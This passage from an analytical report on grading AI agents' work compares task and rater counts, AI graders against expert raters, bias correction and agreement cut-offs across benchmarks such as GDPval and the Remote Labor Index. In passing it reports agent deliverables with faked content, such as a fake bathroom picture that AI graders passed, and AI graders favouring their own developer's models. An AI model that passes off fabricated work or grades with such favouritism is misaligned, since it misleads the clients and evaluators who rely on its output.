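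These calculations assume that the tasks are a sample from a larger body of work. *On the Dependability and Feasibility of Layperson Ratings of Divergent Thinking* makes a similar assumption about raters, treating them as an interchangeable random sample from an infinite pool. A developer who only wants to know how an agent did on these 220 tasks can ignore the agent-task variance. The standard error is then 0.026 with one rater per task and 0.015 with three, so extra raters are much more useful in this case. But few people care only about these 220 tasks, and a score with that smaller error is weak evidence of how the agent would do on other work.

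### When extra raters are worth buying

Creating a task usually takes expert time. On GDPval, a professional has to produce a reference deliverable for each task, which takes 404 minutes on average. The table estimates the expert time needed to evaluate a single agent under two designs, using the 109-minute figure for grading.

| Expert hours | 220 tasks, three raters each | 660 tasks, one rater each |
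|---|---|---|
| Producing reference deliverables | 1,481 | 4,444 |
| Grading | 1,199 | 1,199 |
| Total | 2,680 | 5,643 |
| Standard error (illustrative) | 0.026 | 0.019 |

At the median wages that Patwardhan and colleagues used, the first design costs about $136,000 and the second about $295,000. They think these wages are probably too low for such experienced people. The figures also leave out the time needed to write and check the tasks, and each GDPval task went through an average of five human reviews.

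The second design is more precise but takes twice as many hours. The first design's 2,680 hours would be enough to produce and grade only 313 tasks with one rater each, for a standard error of 0.028, slightly larger than with 220 tasks and three raters each. Extra raters are therefore reasonable when a benchmark's developers have to produce the tasks and will use them only once.

The best number of tasks and raters changes when several agents are tested on the same tasks. OpenAI tested seven models on GDPval and could compare each model's work with the same reference deliverables. For seven agents, 220 tasks with three raters would take 9,874 hours. Using 507 tasks with one rater would take the same time and lower the standard error from 0.026 to 0.022.

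A general rule covers both cases. The most economical number of raters per task is

√((cost of a task / cost of a rating) × (residual variance / agent-task variance))

With GDPval's times and the illustrative variances, the rule gives 2.4 raters for one agent and 0.9 for seven, because the seven agents split the cost of each task. With the Remote Labor Index's 28.9 hours per project and 11.4 minutes per rating, it suggests 15 raters for one agent and 6 if six agents share the cost. Three raters seem few by comparison, though finished projects may have cost less than new ones would, and ratings probably take longer now.

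GDPval's full set contains 1,320 tasks, but the published scores come from 220 of them. With the illustrative variances, one rating on each of the 1,320 tasks would have given a standard error of 0.014, compared with 0.023 for nine ratings on each of the 220. It would also have taken a third fewer ratings and required no new tasks. But OpenAI would have learned less about how often experts agree and how much a model's work varies from one attempt to the next.

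Sometimes more tasks are unavailable. With Epoch AI's 11 tasks and the illustrative variances, the standard error is 15 percentage points with one rater, 12 with three and 10 with ten. Extra raters help, but the score stays very rough because even an unlimited number of raters would leave an error of almost 10 points.

Extra raters are also necessary when someone will act on the grade of a single deliverable, for example to decide whether a client gets the agent's floor plan. Grading other tasks can't correct a mistake about that plan.

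Researchers may also want to study how much experts disagree. An agent can win 50% of its comparisons because experts unanimously prefer its work on half the tasks, or because they are evenly split on every task. A company choosing which tasks to delegate would want to distinguish these cases, which requires more than one rating per deliverable.

### Recent studies of the trade-off

The best test with professional raters comes from machine translation. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024), professional translators marked errors in the output of 15 English–German and 13 English–Chinese systems. Three translators graded every system's version of each of the 181 source documents.

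Riley and colleagues then simulated smaller studies by drawing subsets of these ratings. For each design, they measured how often a repeat of the study would preserve the direction of every significant difference found in the first. In both languages, rating n documents once each gave consistently more stable results than rating n/2 documents twice each.

Their data also show that translators agree more closely on how systems rank when the rankings cover many documents. They compared pairs of translators' rankings using Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that is 1 when two rankings match and 0 when they are unrelated. For English–Chinese, tau averaged 0.29 when the rankings were based on a single document and 0.85 when they were based on all the documents both translators had graded. For English–German, it rose from 0.40 to 0.69.

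The result may not fully apply to agents' work. Riley and colleagues had at most three ratings per translation, studied rankings rather than absolute quality, and warn that other kinds of evaluation may have different patterns of error. A news article is also much cheaper to obtain than a completed freelance project. The result does have some theoretical support. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, cite work by Dorner and Hardt in which, under particular assumptions about binary comparisons, large enough budgets can favour labelling more items over relabelling the same ones.

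Two other papers seem to reach the opposite conclusion. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024) simulated comparisons of two AI models based on data such as ratings of toxic comments. It found that five to ten responses per item were too few for many common metrics, and that a fixed budget could give more reliable results with as many as 100 responses per item. A follow-up on categorical data, *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025), found that 1,000 ratings or fewer in total were enough for every dataset on at least one metric, almost always with more than ten ratings per item.

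The disagreement arises mostly because the ratings serve different purposes. In these simulations, the better model is the one whose responses more closely match people's. If 60% of people find a comment offensive, a good model should reflect that split. Three raters can't measure that split reliably, because there is a 22% chance that all three would call the comment offensive. Many of the metrics also add up the gaps between model and people across comments. Noise in the ratings inflates the gap on every comment, so adding comments doesn't cancel the error.

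GDPval averages experts' verdicts on the agent's work, so an undeserved win on one task can offset an undeserved loss on another. The case for more tasks therefore still holds. The toxicity studies become relevant if a benchmark is meant to report how opinion splits on each deliverable.

### How many different people do the grading

The calculations so far gave each task its own raters, but most real raters grade several tasks. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters by repeating such simulations while tracking who gave each rating. In one dataset, the same raters labelled all 20 comments in a batch. When the simulation kept those batches together, the number of ratings needed for a significant difference in accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500. A rater who is quick to call comments toxic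 affects all 20 ratings, so they contain less information than 20 ratings from different people.

An agent benchmark has the same problem if one expert grades all the tasks in an occupation. Suppose that 0.03 of the 0.15 residual variance comes from raters who consistently like or dislike a particular agent's work. Only adding more raters reduces that part. The table applies this to GDPval's 44 occupations.

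| Design | Different raters per occupation | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 220 tasks, one rating each | 1 | 0.041 |
| 220 tasks, three ratings each | 3 | 0.029 |
| 660 tasks, one rating each | 1 | 0.032 |
| 660 tasks, one rating each | 3 | 0.024 |

With only one rater per occupation, 660 tasks give a less precise score than 220 tasks that three raters each grade. If three raters split the tasks in each occupation, the 660 tasks give the more precise score. A benchmark that replaces repeated ratings with more tasks should therefore keep as many raters as before, and publish the number of raters along with the number of ratings.

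The stability of a ranking also depends on which agents each rater grades. Riley and colleagues got much more stable rankings when the same translator graded every system's version of a document. For English–German, this roughly doubled stability compared with assigning the versions at random. Having one rater grade every agent's work on a task cancels out differences in how harshly raters grade. It should also save time on long tasks, because the rater reads the brief and its files only once.

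### Grading some deliverables twice

If every deliverable gets only one rating, researchers can't measure agreement. They also can't separate the agent-task variance from the residual, as Stanford AIMS Lab points out, so they can't tell whether the next version of the benchmark needs more raters or more tasks. A good compromise is to give most deliverables one rating and a random sample two or more.

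Mixed designs like this already exist in machine learning. *"Garbage In, Garbage Out" Revisited* (2021), a survey of how researchers report human labelling, had to allow for papers in which several people labelled a small share of the items and one person labelled the rest. *ProactBench* (2026), which tests whether AI assistants go beyond what the user asked for, calculates Krippendorff's alpha only from items with at least two raters and reports 0.69 (95% interval 0.60 to 0.76). Giving the interval is good practice because an alpha based on a small sample of repeated ratings can be misleading.

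Suppose a benchmark regrades 66 of its 660 deliverables, which adds about 120 expert hours. If the two raters agree on 70% of them and chance agreement is 50%, kappa is 0.40, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.18 to 0.62. That range includes both the poor agreement of some grant reviewers and better agreement than almost any in peer review. Narrowing the interval to ±0.10 requires regrading about 320 deliverables. A benchmark can reach that number by pooling agents, provided that raters agree about equally well on each agent's work. For example, regrading 66 deliverables from each of seven agents gives 462 pairs of grades.

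The sample of regraded deliverables has to be random. If researchers regrade only the deliverables that the first rater found difficult, agreement will look too low, and if they regrade only obvious failures, it will look too high.

The overlaps can also link raters to each other. For English–German, Riley and colleagues divided the documents into seven batches and rotated seven translators through them. Translators A, B and C graded the first batch, B, C and D the second, and so on until G, A and B graded the last. Each translator shared documents with four others, so all seven were linked directly or indirectly, which is enough to correct for differences in how harshly they grade. For English–Chinese, three translators graded one half of the documents and three others graded the second half, so no shared documents linked the two groups.

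A benchmark could use the same rotation for its regraded sample, with each rater regrading a few deliverables from the next rater's batch. It would need a separate rotation for each occupation, or at least for each group of occupations whose members can judge one another's work.

### Errors that raters share

If raters' errors are correlated, the error variance of an average of m raters is

c + (v − c) / m

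Here v is the variance of one rater's error, and c is the covariance between two raters' errors, which measures how much error they share. Adding raters shrinks the second term but does not change c.

Suppose the variance in quality between deliverables is 0.40 and each rater's error variance is 0.60, of which 0.12 comes from errors that all raters share. The average of six raters has an error variance of 0.12 + 0.48/6 = 0.20, so 67% of the variance in their averages reflects quality. Researchers who didn't know about the shared error would mistake it for quality, because it affects all the raters' scores in the same way. They would measure a single-rater reliability of 0.52 and calculate a panel reliability of 0.87. As the panel grew, the calculated reliability would approach 1, but the share of variance that reflects quality would approach only 77%.

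Using more tasks reduces the effect of errors that all the raters share, as long as those errors vary from task to task. If the raters all miss a fault in an agent's floor plan and then all miss a merit in its next report, such mistakes tend to cancel over many tasks. More tasks won't remove a constant bias, such as a preference for neat formatting.

AI graders tend to make similar mistakes, which limits how much adding more of them helps. Li and colleagues had 32 language models answer questions about how sentences relate to each other, and compared the spread of their answers with that of a large group of people. On three sets of questions, the 32 models matched the human spread about as closely as two to four randomly chosen people would. The calculation suggests that adding any number of similar models would barely improve the match.

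Human experts may share fewer errors than language models do, but researchers can't count the shared errors from ordinary grading records. They would need to have several experts grade the same deliverables with known faults, such as spreadsheets with formulas made wrong on purpose, and count how often the experts miss the same fault.

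## Can an AI grader stand in for the experts?

Experts need about 1,200 hours to grade one agent's work on GDPval, so many published scores for new agents now come from AI graders. These graders often rank agents in roughly the right order, but they can be badly wrong about how much of the work is acceptable.

The simplest AI grader is a language model with a prompt containing the task, the deliverable and grading instructions. To grade a spreadsheet or a 3D model, it also needs software to open the files, which makes it an agent. Like a human rater, it can apply a rubric, give an overall judgement or pick the better of two deliverables. Developers check it by having experts grade some of the same work. They may look at how often the grader and the experts agree, how far apart their average scores are, or whether they rank the agents in the same order. A grader can pass one of these checks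 and fail another.

GDPval-AA uses GDPval's 220 public tasks but replaces the expert raters with AI graders, which choose between unlabelled deliverables from two agents. Their choices are converted into ratings on the Elo scale, a version of the Bradley–Terry scale used in chess. The *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* leaderboard, run by the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, ranks Claude Opus 5.5 first with 1,866 and Fable 5.2 sixth with 1,830. On the usual Elo scale, a 36-point lead means winning about 55% of comparisons. On the Remote Labor Index, however, Fable 5.2 scored almost twice as high as Opus 5.5. The two benchmarks use different tasks, so both rankings could be right. Ruling out the AI graders as the cause of the difference would require expert grades on the GDPval tasks.

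The first version of GDPval-AA had a single grader, Gemini 3 Pro, according to *Independent AI Testing Authority Turns from Saturated Knowledge Benchmarks*. systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2* reports that a rotating panel of three models replaced it in June 2026, with human experts' work rated at about 1,000. Version 2.1 sets the scale by assigning a rating of 1,600 to an AI model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, so human experts' work is no longer the reference point.

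Using a panel of AI graders reduces the effect of each grader's preference for its own developer's models but doesn't remove it. On AA-Briefcase, a newer benchmark of office work described in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, each verdict comes from one of three models, made by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. If each model favoured its own developer's agents by nine percentage points, agents from those three companies would gain three points on average, while agents from Meta would gain nothing. AA-Briefcase and another benchmark with AI graders account for 20 of the 25 percentage points that Artificial Analysis' general index gives to knowledge work.

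### A grader tuned on weaker agents

In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety tested whether an AI grader could replace the human raters on the Remote Labor Index. The grader was an agent that opened both the AI's and the professional's files in real applications and judged whether a client would accept the AI's work. The researchers adjusted its pass mark until it passed about the same share of four earlier agents' work as human raters had (3.3%). They then used it to grade two newer agents.

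| | Four earlier agents | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human pass rate | 3.3% | 6.25% | 8.33% |
| AI grader's pass rate | about 3% | 17.9% | 18.8% |
| Projects passed by humans, of 240 | – | 15 | 20 |
| Projects passed by the AI grader, of 240 | – | 43 | 45 |
| Share of unacceptable work that the AI grader passed (calculated) | at most about 3% | at least 12% | at least 11% |

The last row shows that the grader passed at least 28 of the 225 GPT-5.5 projects that humans had failed, even assuming it passed all 15 that they had accepted. It passed only about 3% of all the earlier agents' projects, so it can't have passed more than about 3% of their unacceptable ones. The grader therefore passed the newer agents' failures at least about four times as often.

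Tuning a pass mark can produce the right number of passes even if the grader passes the wrong deliverables, because wrongly passed work can offset wrongly failed work. These errors cancel out only while the work stays similar. Early failures were often empty or truncated files, which are easy to score low, but a grader has to open the 3D project to find out that GPT-5.5's bathroom picture is fake. The Center for AI Safety points out that operating such software is one of the things agents do worst, so an AI grader shares this weakness with the agents it grades.

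The new setup may have made this worse, because in the July tests an AI inspector had already checked each deliverable. A similar AI grader would probably miss many of the faults the inspector missed.

The AI grader still ranked the agents in nearly the same order as the human raters, with a Spearman correlation of 0.90 (1 means identical rankings). Some of that agreement was easy to achieve, because the two new agents were clearly better than the rest. If the figure covers these six agents, a grader that separated the new agents from the old ones and ordered each group at random would average 0.69. Of the two new agents, human raters passed five more projects by Opus 4.8 than by GPT-5.5, while the AI grader passed only two more. The Center for AI Safety concludes that such a grader can track relative progress but not measure absolute capability. That seems right when the differences between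 agents are large, but when they are small, even the ranking is doubtful.

### Five points below the experts

OpenAI's grader for GDPval, based on GPT-5, compares an agent's deliverable with a professional's, as the experts do. Patwardhan and colleagues found that it agreed with an expert 65.7% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time. They describe this as within five points of human agreement, which makes the grader sound almost as good as an expert.

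But chance agreement is about 51% when a model wins almost as often as it loses. Agreement between experts exceeds chance by 19.8 percentage points, while agreement between the grader and an expert exceeds it by 14.7, about a quarter less. Chance-corrected agreement is 0.40 between experts and 0.30 between the grader and an expert.

We can also estimate how well a single expert and the AI grader each match the consensus of a very large panel of experts. If we treat the chance-corrected figures as correlations, one expert's verdict correlates with that consensus at √0.40 = 0.63, and the grader's at 0.30 / 0.63 = 0.47. Grading the same work again with the same model won't help much if it repeats its mistakes, whereas a second expert adds a partly independent opinion.

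Closing the five-point gap wouldn't prove that the grader was as accurate as the experts. Suppose experts choose the neater of two reports 80% of the time, and neatness has nothing to do with which report is better. Two experts then agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). A grader that always chooses the neater report agrees with each expert 80% of the time, but it chooses the better report only half the time. If experts instead chose the better report 80% of the time, a grader that always chose the better report would produce the same agreement figures.

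A grader can also agree well with experts on average and still make errors that favour particular agents. Patwardhan and colleagues report that their grader agreed less with experts about capable OpenAI models, and came closest to the human level of agreement on other companies' models. They link this to evidence that language models often prefer their own output. Lower agreement alone doesn't show favouritism, because the experts also agreed less with each other about stronger models.

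One later result suggests that the grader is too generous to GPT-5. The developers of Inspect Evals, an open-source collection of AI tests, ran GPT-5 at its low reasoning setting on the GDPval tasks and sent the deliverables to OpenAI's grader. GPT-5 scored 47.3%, plus or minus 6.2 points, whereas OpenAI's official figure for wins and ties was 34.6%. The developers gave GPT-5 different tools than OpenAI had, which could explain part of the gap.

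Some of the grader's errors have simpler causes. It has no internet access, can run only Python programs, lacks some fonts and struggles with sounds other than speech. Better tools could fix many of these problems, but they wouldn't remove a preference for its own style.

### Grading research

Scientists are well placed to judge follow-ups to their own papers. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) asked ten scientists, most of them at US national laboratories, to propose unpublished follow-ups to 15 of their papers and to state what a successful one must achieve. Nine agents each wrote all 15 follow-up papers. GPT-6 Astra graded each submission's paper, code and experiment logs four times against detailed rubrics, and a majority of the four runs decided each item. Grading took about 28 minutes per submission, and none of the 135 submissions met every requirement.

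To check the grader, Lee and colleagues gave the original authors three of the agents' papers each, without saying which agent had written them. The researchers split the authors' comments into separate criticisms and checked whether the rubric covered each one and whether the AI grader had reached the same verdict. The counts below were calculated from the percentages they report.

| Question to the original author | Criticisms | Covered by the rubric | AI grader agreed |
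|---|---|---|---|
| Did the paper achieve the follow-up's goal? | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| What are its major weaknesses? | 133 | 125 | 104 |
| Is it near the original paper's quality and impact? | 73 | 55 | 35 |

The perfect score in the first row is weak evidence, because a grader that failed every paper would probably have done just as well. In the other rows, the AI grader matched 78% of the criticisms about weaknesses but only 48% of those about quality. One scientist complained that a paper summarised earlier work without explaining how it motivated the new method, but the AI grader had rated this discussion of earlier work as substantive because it included the comparisons.

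This check can reveal faults that the AI grader missed, but not faults that it reported by mistake. It also left out the papers by GPT-6 Astra, which was both the grader and the agent with the best results. GPT-6 Astra's papers passed the integrity check, which looks for made-up or unsupported results, on 11 of 15 problems, compared with 4 for Opus 5.5. The difference may be real, but it would be more convincing if experts checked some of GPT-6 Astra's papers.

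An AI grader can compare a paper with its code and logs more thoroughly than most reviewers have time for. GPT-6 Astra found mismatches between paper and code in 90 submissions. Developers can check a sample of such findings more easily than a verdict on a paper's impact, because each finding points to specific lines in the files.

Repeated grading was fairly consistent. When each model graded a sample of 52 submissions four times, GPT-6 Astra gave the same overall grade every time to 86.5% of them and Opus 5.5 to 57.7%. Opus 5.5 was more consistent on individual rubric items, but its few changes of verdict fell on items that decided the overall grade more often than GPT-6 Astra's did. This is a risk whenever a submission has to pass every item.

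Research proposals are harder to grade than finished work because there are no results to check. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models could predict which of two AI-safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. The researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

Before discussion, the researchers' estimated agreement was only 53%, compared with 50% by chance. It rose to 68% for preferences that researchers held with strong confidence after discussion. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs with scores at least two points apart on a five-point scale. On the remaining 92 pairs, estimated human agreement was 77%, and the best model, Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences 60% of the time. These rates correspond to a kappa of about 0.54 for the researchers and 0.20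 for Fable 5.

The human figure is an estimate because often no other researcher had scored both proposals in a pair. Baig and colleagues therefore took each proposal's score from a random researcher in the other discussion pair, so the two scores could come from different people, one of whom graded more harshly. On the 50 pairs where one other researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%. Both figures apply to unusually clear cases, and experts would agree less often on a random pair of proposals.

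Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. If these pairs are among the 92, it got only about four of the other 18 right. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that, when two proposals answer the same question, models give too much weight to how directly each one answers it.

A reader of *TASTE* objected on the forum LessWrong that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and that Fable 5 did little reasoning and no web searches. The researchers and the model might both grade better with more effort. Baig and colleagues found that Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, even though both were among the best models on general benchmarks for agents. With 92 pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about ten points, so small differences between models could be due to chance.

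### Simple prompts and elaborate ones

Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) compared five ways of giving an AI grader a rubric in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organisation RAND. The simplest is to put the whole rubric in one prompt. The other four are to have an AI rewrite the rubric, to grade each item separately, to split the rubric into weighted sub-criteria, and to use software to search for the prompt that works best on practice examples.

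They tested the methods on school essays, answers to biology questions, agents' attempts to order DNA, and replies to harmful requests. The table gives the average gap between expert grades and GPT-4.1's grades, as a percentage of the grading scale. A dash means they didn't test the combination.

| Method | Essays | Biology answers | DNA orders | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole rubric in one prompt | 13.4 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 9.8 |
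| Rubric rewritten by an AI | 13.1 | 12.9 | 13.3 | 43.6 |
| Each item graded separately | – | 14.4 | 8.6 | – |
| Weighted sub-criteria | 13.6 | – | – | 23.5 |
| Prompt found by software | 20.2 | 12.2 | 18.8 | 46.9 |

The single prompt was best or nearly best on every test. Dev and colleagues suspect that the software tuned its prompts too closely to the AI-written practice examples, which may not have resembled the real answers. The Remote Labor Index grader failed in a similar way after its developers tuned it on work that differed from the work it later graded.

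These results come from older models, and newer ones may handle elaborate instructions better. All four tests also involve grading text, and a good prompt won't help a grader that can't operate the software needed to inspect a 3D model.

Dev and colleagues also compared GPT-4.1 with non-experts, three for the essays and three for the biology answers. On the essays, GPT-4.1's grades were three points closer to the experts' than the non-experts' grades were, while the difference in biology could have been due to chance. Because GPT-4.1 did this at less than a thousandth of the cost, these results are a good reason to consider AI graders in place of untrained people. They don't show whether AI graders can replace experts, because the experts' grades were the standard in every test.

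### Correcting AI grades with expert grades

A benchmark can combine a large number of cheap AI grades with a small number of expert grades. In 2023, Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues published a general method for this, called prediction-powered inference. Applied to grading, it takes the average AI grade on a large set of deliverables and adds a correction, which is the average difference between the expert grade and the AI grade on a random sample that both have graded:

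corrected score = average AI grade + average of (expert grade − AI grade)

Suppose an AI grader passes 50% of an agent's 2,000 deliverables. A panel of experts and the AI grader both grade another 200, chosen at random from the same kind of work.

| | Experts pass | Experts fail |
|---|---|---|
| **AI grader passes** | 78 | 20 |
| **AI grader fails** | 4 | 98 |

The experts pass 82 of the 200 and the AI grader passes 98, so the correction is (82 − 98) / 200 = −8 percentage points. The corrected pass rate is 50% − 8% = 42%.

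The variance of the corrected score is

variance of AI grades / 2,000 + variance of the differences / 200

In this example, the variance is 0.25/2,000 + 0.114/200 = 0.00069, which gives a 95% interval of ±5.2 points. The experts' 200 grades alone would give 41% ± 6.8 points. Without an AI grader, the experts would have to grade about 350 deliverables to get the narrower interval.

The saving depends on how closely the AI grades follow the expert grades. If the correlation ρ between them is below about 0.5, the correction still removes the bias but makes the interval wider than it would be with the expert grades alone. A later version of the method avoids this by giving the AI grades less weight when they are less informative. With the best weight and a very large number of AI grades, the variance of the estimate is 1 − ρ² times the variance from using the expert grades alone.

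| AI grader | Correlation with the expert grades (ρ) | Expert grades that 200 are worth |
|---|---|---|
| As good as OpenAI's GDPval grader | 0.30 | 220 |
| Perfect match for the consensus of GDPval's experts | 0.63 | 333 |
| The grader in the example | 0.77 | about 490 |

An AI grader like OpenAI's would therefore save GDPval very little expert time. Even a perfect grader can correlate only so well with an individual expert's verdicts, because it can't predict the noise in them. The correlation in the example is above that limit, so reaching it would require more reliable expert grades than a single GDPval rater gives, such as the verdicts of a panel.

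The correction fails if the expert-graded sample doesn't represent the work being scored. For the four earlier agents in the Remote Labor Index test, the AI grader's pass rate was about right, so the correction would have been close to zero. But GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 needed corrections of −11.7 and −10.4 points. Experts therefore have to grade a new random sample for each new agent, and preferably after any major change to an agent's setup. Sending experts only the cases that were difficult for the AI grader would also distort the correction, unless the researchers know each deliverable's chance of selection and adjust for it.

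Small samples are a particular problem when passes are rare. If experts had graded 40 of the 240 projects by the best agent of 2025, they would have found one pass on average. The correction would have depended mostly on whether the sample happened to contain zero, one or two passes.

The method also treats the expert grades as correct. If the experts and the AI grader all pass the fake bathroom, there is no difference between their grades to correct for, so the error stays in the score.

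Finally, the correction adjusts the average score but leaves the grades of individual deliverables unchanged. In the example, the AI grader passes about 1,000 of the 2,000 deliverables, and experts would reject roughly 200 of those. A company can't use the corrected score of 42% to identify those 200 before they reach a client.

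## How much agreement is enough to trust a score?

Researchers often call an agreement coefficient "fair", "good" or "substantial", using cut-offs from a few well-known publications. These cut-offs are mostly rules of thumb, and none were designed for grading the work of AI agents. Agreement doesn't show that the work is good, even when it is perfect, but a fairly low level can be enough to rank two agents over hundreds of tasks.

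### Where the cut-offs come from

The best-known scale for kappa comes from Landis and Koch (1977), *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*. The paper analysed how two neurologists, one in Winnipeg and one in New Orleans, diagnosed multiple sclerosis from the same patients' records. To describe the results consistently, it called a kappa of up to 0.20 slight, 0.21 to 0.40 fair, 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 substantial and anything higher almost perfect. The neurologists agreed on 43% of the Winnipeg patients, which gives a kappa of 0.208, between the ranges for slight and fair. Landis and Koch called the divisions "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for discussing that one example.

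Klaus Krippendorff proposed a cut-off of 0.8 for his alpha because he had observed that correlations in content analysis tend to be insignificant when reliability is lower, according to Reidsma and Carletta's *Reliability Measurement without Limits* (2008). In that field, people sort texts into categories and researchers look for correlations between the results. His 2019 advice, as summarised in *Sample Size and Decision Rules*, part of the manual for the text-analysis software ATLAS.ti, is that researchers should reject data with an alpha below 0.667, can usually rely on data at 0.8 or above, and should be stricter when the results affect people's lives.

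Domenic Cicchetti's 1994 article in *Psychological Assessment* offers clinicians rules of thumb for choosing a psychological test for a patient, drawing on his own experience of developing tests. By his rules, an ICC is excellent from 0.75 upwards, good from 0.60, fair from 0.40 and poor if it is any lower (as listed by the test publisher Pearson, 2017).

Koo and Li (2016), in *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*, state that there are no standard values for an acceptable ICC. Citing a textbook, they suggest four bands: poor below 0.5, moderate up to 0.75, good up to 0.9 and excellent above that. They apply the bands to the 95% confidence interval, so an ICC of 0.78 with an interval from 0.72 to 0.84 is moderate to good. They also recommend at least 30 varied samples and at least three raters.

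These bands are easy to mix up. *SUST Bangla Emotional Speech Corpus (SUBESCO)*, a 2021 paper on a collection of voice recordings, attributes Cicchetti's bands to Koo and Li. It also describes its own ICC of 0.751 as good, although that value is excellent under the bands it lists.

The four scales can give very different verdicts on the same number.

| Coefficient | Landis and Koch | Cicchetti | Koo and Li | Krippendorff |
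|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | Fair | Poor | Poor | Reject |
| 0.40 | Fair | Fair | Poor | Reject |
| 0.65 | Substantial | Good | Moderate | Reject |
| 0.78 | Substantial | Excellent | Good | Tentative conclusions only |

The scales are for different coefficients, but that explains little of why they differ, since kappa and the ICC are closely related. Agreement among GDPval's raters is roughly at the level in the second row.

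### Why no single cut-off works

Equally skilled raters can score above or below a cut-off for kappa, depending on how much of the work they grade is acceptable. For example, two raters might each pass 90% of acceptable deliverables and fail 97% of unacceptable ones, with independent errors. If 2% of the work is acceptable, they will agree 94% of the time, with a kappa of 0.33. If 41% is acceptable, they will agree only 89% of the time, but kappa will be 0.77. By Krippendorff's rule, the first kappa is too low to accept the grades, and the second is high enough to accept them tentatively.

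Passing a cut-off also doesn't show whether labellers' mistakes are random or come from shared habits. Krippendorff's argument for 0.8 assumes that disagreement is random, and Reidsma and Carletta tested what happens when it isn't. They simulated 3,000 items with known correct labels, added mistakes of the kind human labellers might make, and trained a neural network on 2,000 of the items. When the mistakes were random, the network scored higher against the correct labels than against the flawed ones, which researchers would normally use to test it. When the simulated labellers overused one label, the network learned to overuse it too, and its accuracy could look better than it was. This could happen even with a kappa above 0.8 if the real pattern in the data was weak. They conclude that no single threshold can work and that researchers should look for patterns in the disagreements.

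The number of grades behind a decision matters too. *Reliability of the PEDro scale*, a study of a checklist for judging clinical trials, uses a minimum ICC of 0.70 for conclusions about groups of trials and 0.90 for conclusions about one trial. The reason for the difference is clear from the standard error of a single score:

standard error = standard deviation of the scores × √(1 − reliability)

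With a reliability of 0.70, the 95% interval around one deliverable's score is about ±1.1 standard deviations, and with 0.90 it is still about ±0.6. If grading errors are independent, averaging the scores of 100 deliverables reduces the interval due to those errors to about ±0.11 standard deviations at a reliability of 0.70.

Cut-offs are also easier to meet when studies apply them to a panel's average grade. *Systematic CT evaluation of reduction and hardware positioning of surgically treated calcaneal fractures* does this with Cicchetti's cut-off of 0.60.

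### Ranking two agents

Errors that favour one agent, such as raters preferring its writing style, are the main danger when ranking agents. Using the same raters for both agents doesn't cancel these errors out. Random errors are less of a problem because they widen the uncertainty interval around the difference between the agents' scores, so readers can see their effect.

The most useful figure to report is therefore that gap with its 95% interval, calculated from tasks that both agents attempted. Researchers can estimate the interval by repeatedly drawing random sets of tasks and raters from their data and recalculating the gap each time. If they also report an ICC, it should be the consistency form, which ignores differences in how harshly raters grade.

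On the Remote Labor Index, Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% and Opus 5.5 scored 21.3%. The gap is 20 points, plus or minus 8 if we treat each agent's 240 verdicts as a separate random sample. Opus 5.5 led GPT-6 Astra by half a point, but the margin of error is about 7 points, so those two are effectively tied. The true margins of error are probably a little smaller, because the agents attempted the same projects.

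Raters don't need to reach a minimum level of agreement to establish a large gap between two agents. Raters with a reliability of 0.2 to 0.4, the usual range for professional reviewers, can do it as long as they don't favour either agent.

Ranking also benefits from a finer scale than pass or fail. *The Effect of Number of Rating Scale Categories on Levels of Interrater Reliability*, a computer simulation study by Cicchetti, Showalter and Tyrer, found that reliability rose steadily up to seven grades, with no substantial gain beyond that, even at 100. A benchmark that reports only pass rates loses some of the information a finer scale would provide.

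### Estimating the share of acceptable work

For a pass rate, wrongly passed and wrongly failed work both matter, and they rarely balance. Call the share of acceptable work that raters pass their sensitivity, and the share of unacceptable work that they fail their specificity. The observed passes are the acceptable deliverables that raters passed correctly plus the unacceptable ones that they passed by mistake:

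observed pass rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

The imaginary raters above have a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.97. If 2% of an agent's work is acceptable, the observed rate is 0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.03 = 4.7%, more than twice the true rate. If 41% is acceptable, the observed rate is 0.41 × 0.90 + 0.59 × 0.03 = 38.7%, slightly below the true rate. If an agent improved from 2% to 41%, its true rate would rise about twentyfold, but its observed rate would rise only about eightfold.

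When only 2% of the work is acceptable, mistaken passes outnumber mistaken fails because raters have many more chances to make them. The two kinds of error cancel out only when about 23% of the work is acceptable.

A majority vote of three raters helps if their errors are independent. The vote wrongly passes unacceptable work only when at least two raters make the same mistake:

3 × 0.03² × 0.97 + 0.03³ = 0.26%

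By the same calculation, the vote's sensitivity is 97.2%. A true rate of 2% then appears as 2.2%.

Raters' errors are probably correlated, since a convincing picture of a bathroom can fool all of them. Suppose all three raters follow the same cue on some share of deliverables, giving the same verdict, right or wrong, and judge the rest independently. That share then equals the correlation between their errors.

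| Raters | Observed rate if 2% is acceptable | Observed rate if 41% is acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| One | 4.7% | 38.7% |
| Three, independent errors | 2.2% | 40.0% |
| Three, correlation of 0.3 | 3.0% | 39.6% |
| Three, correlation of 0.5 | 3.5% | 39.3% |
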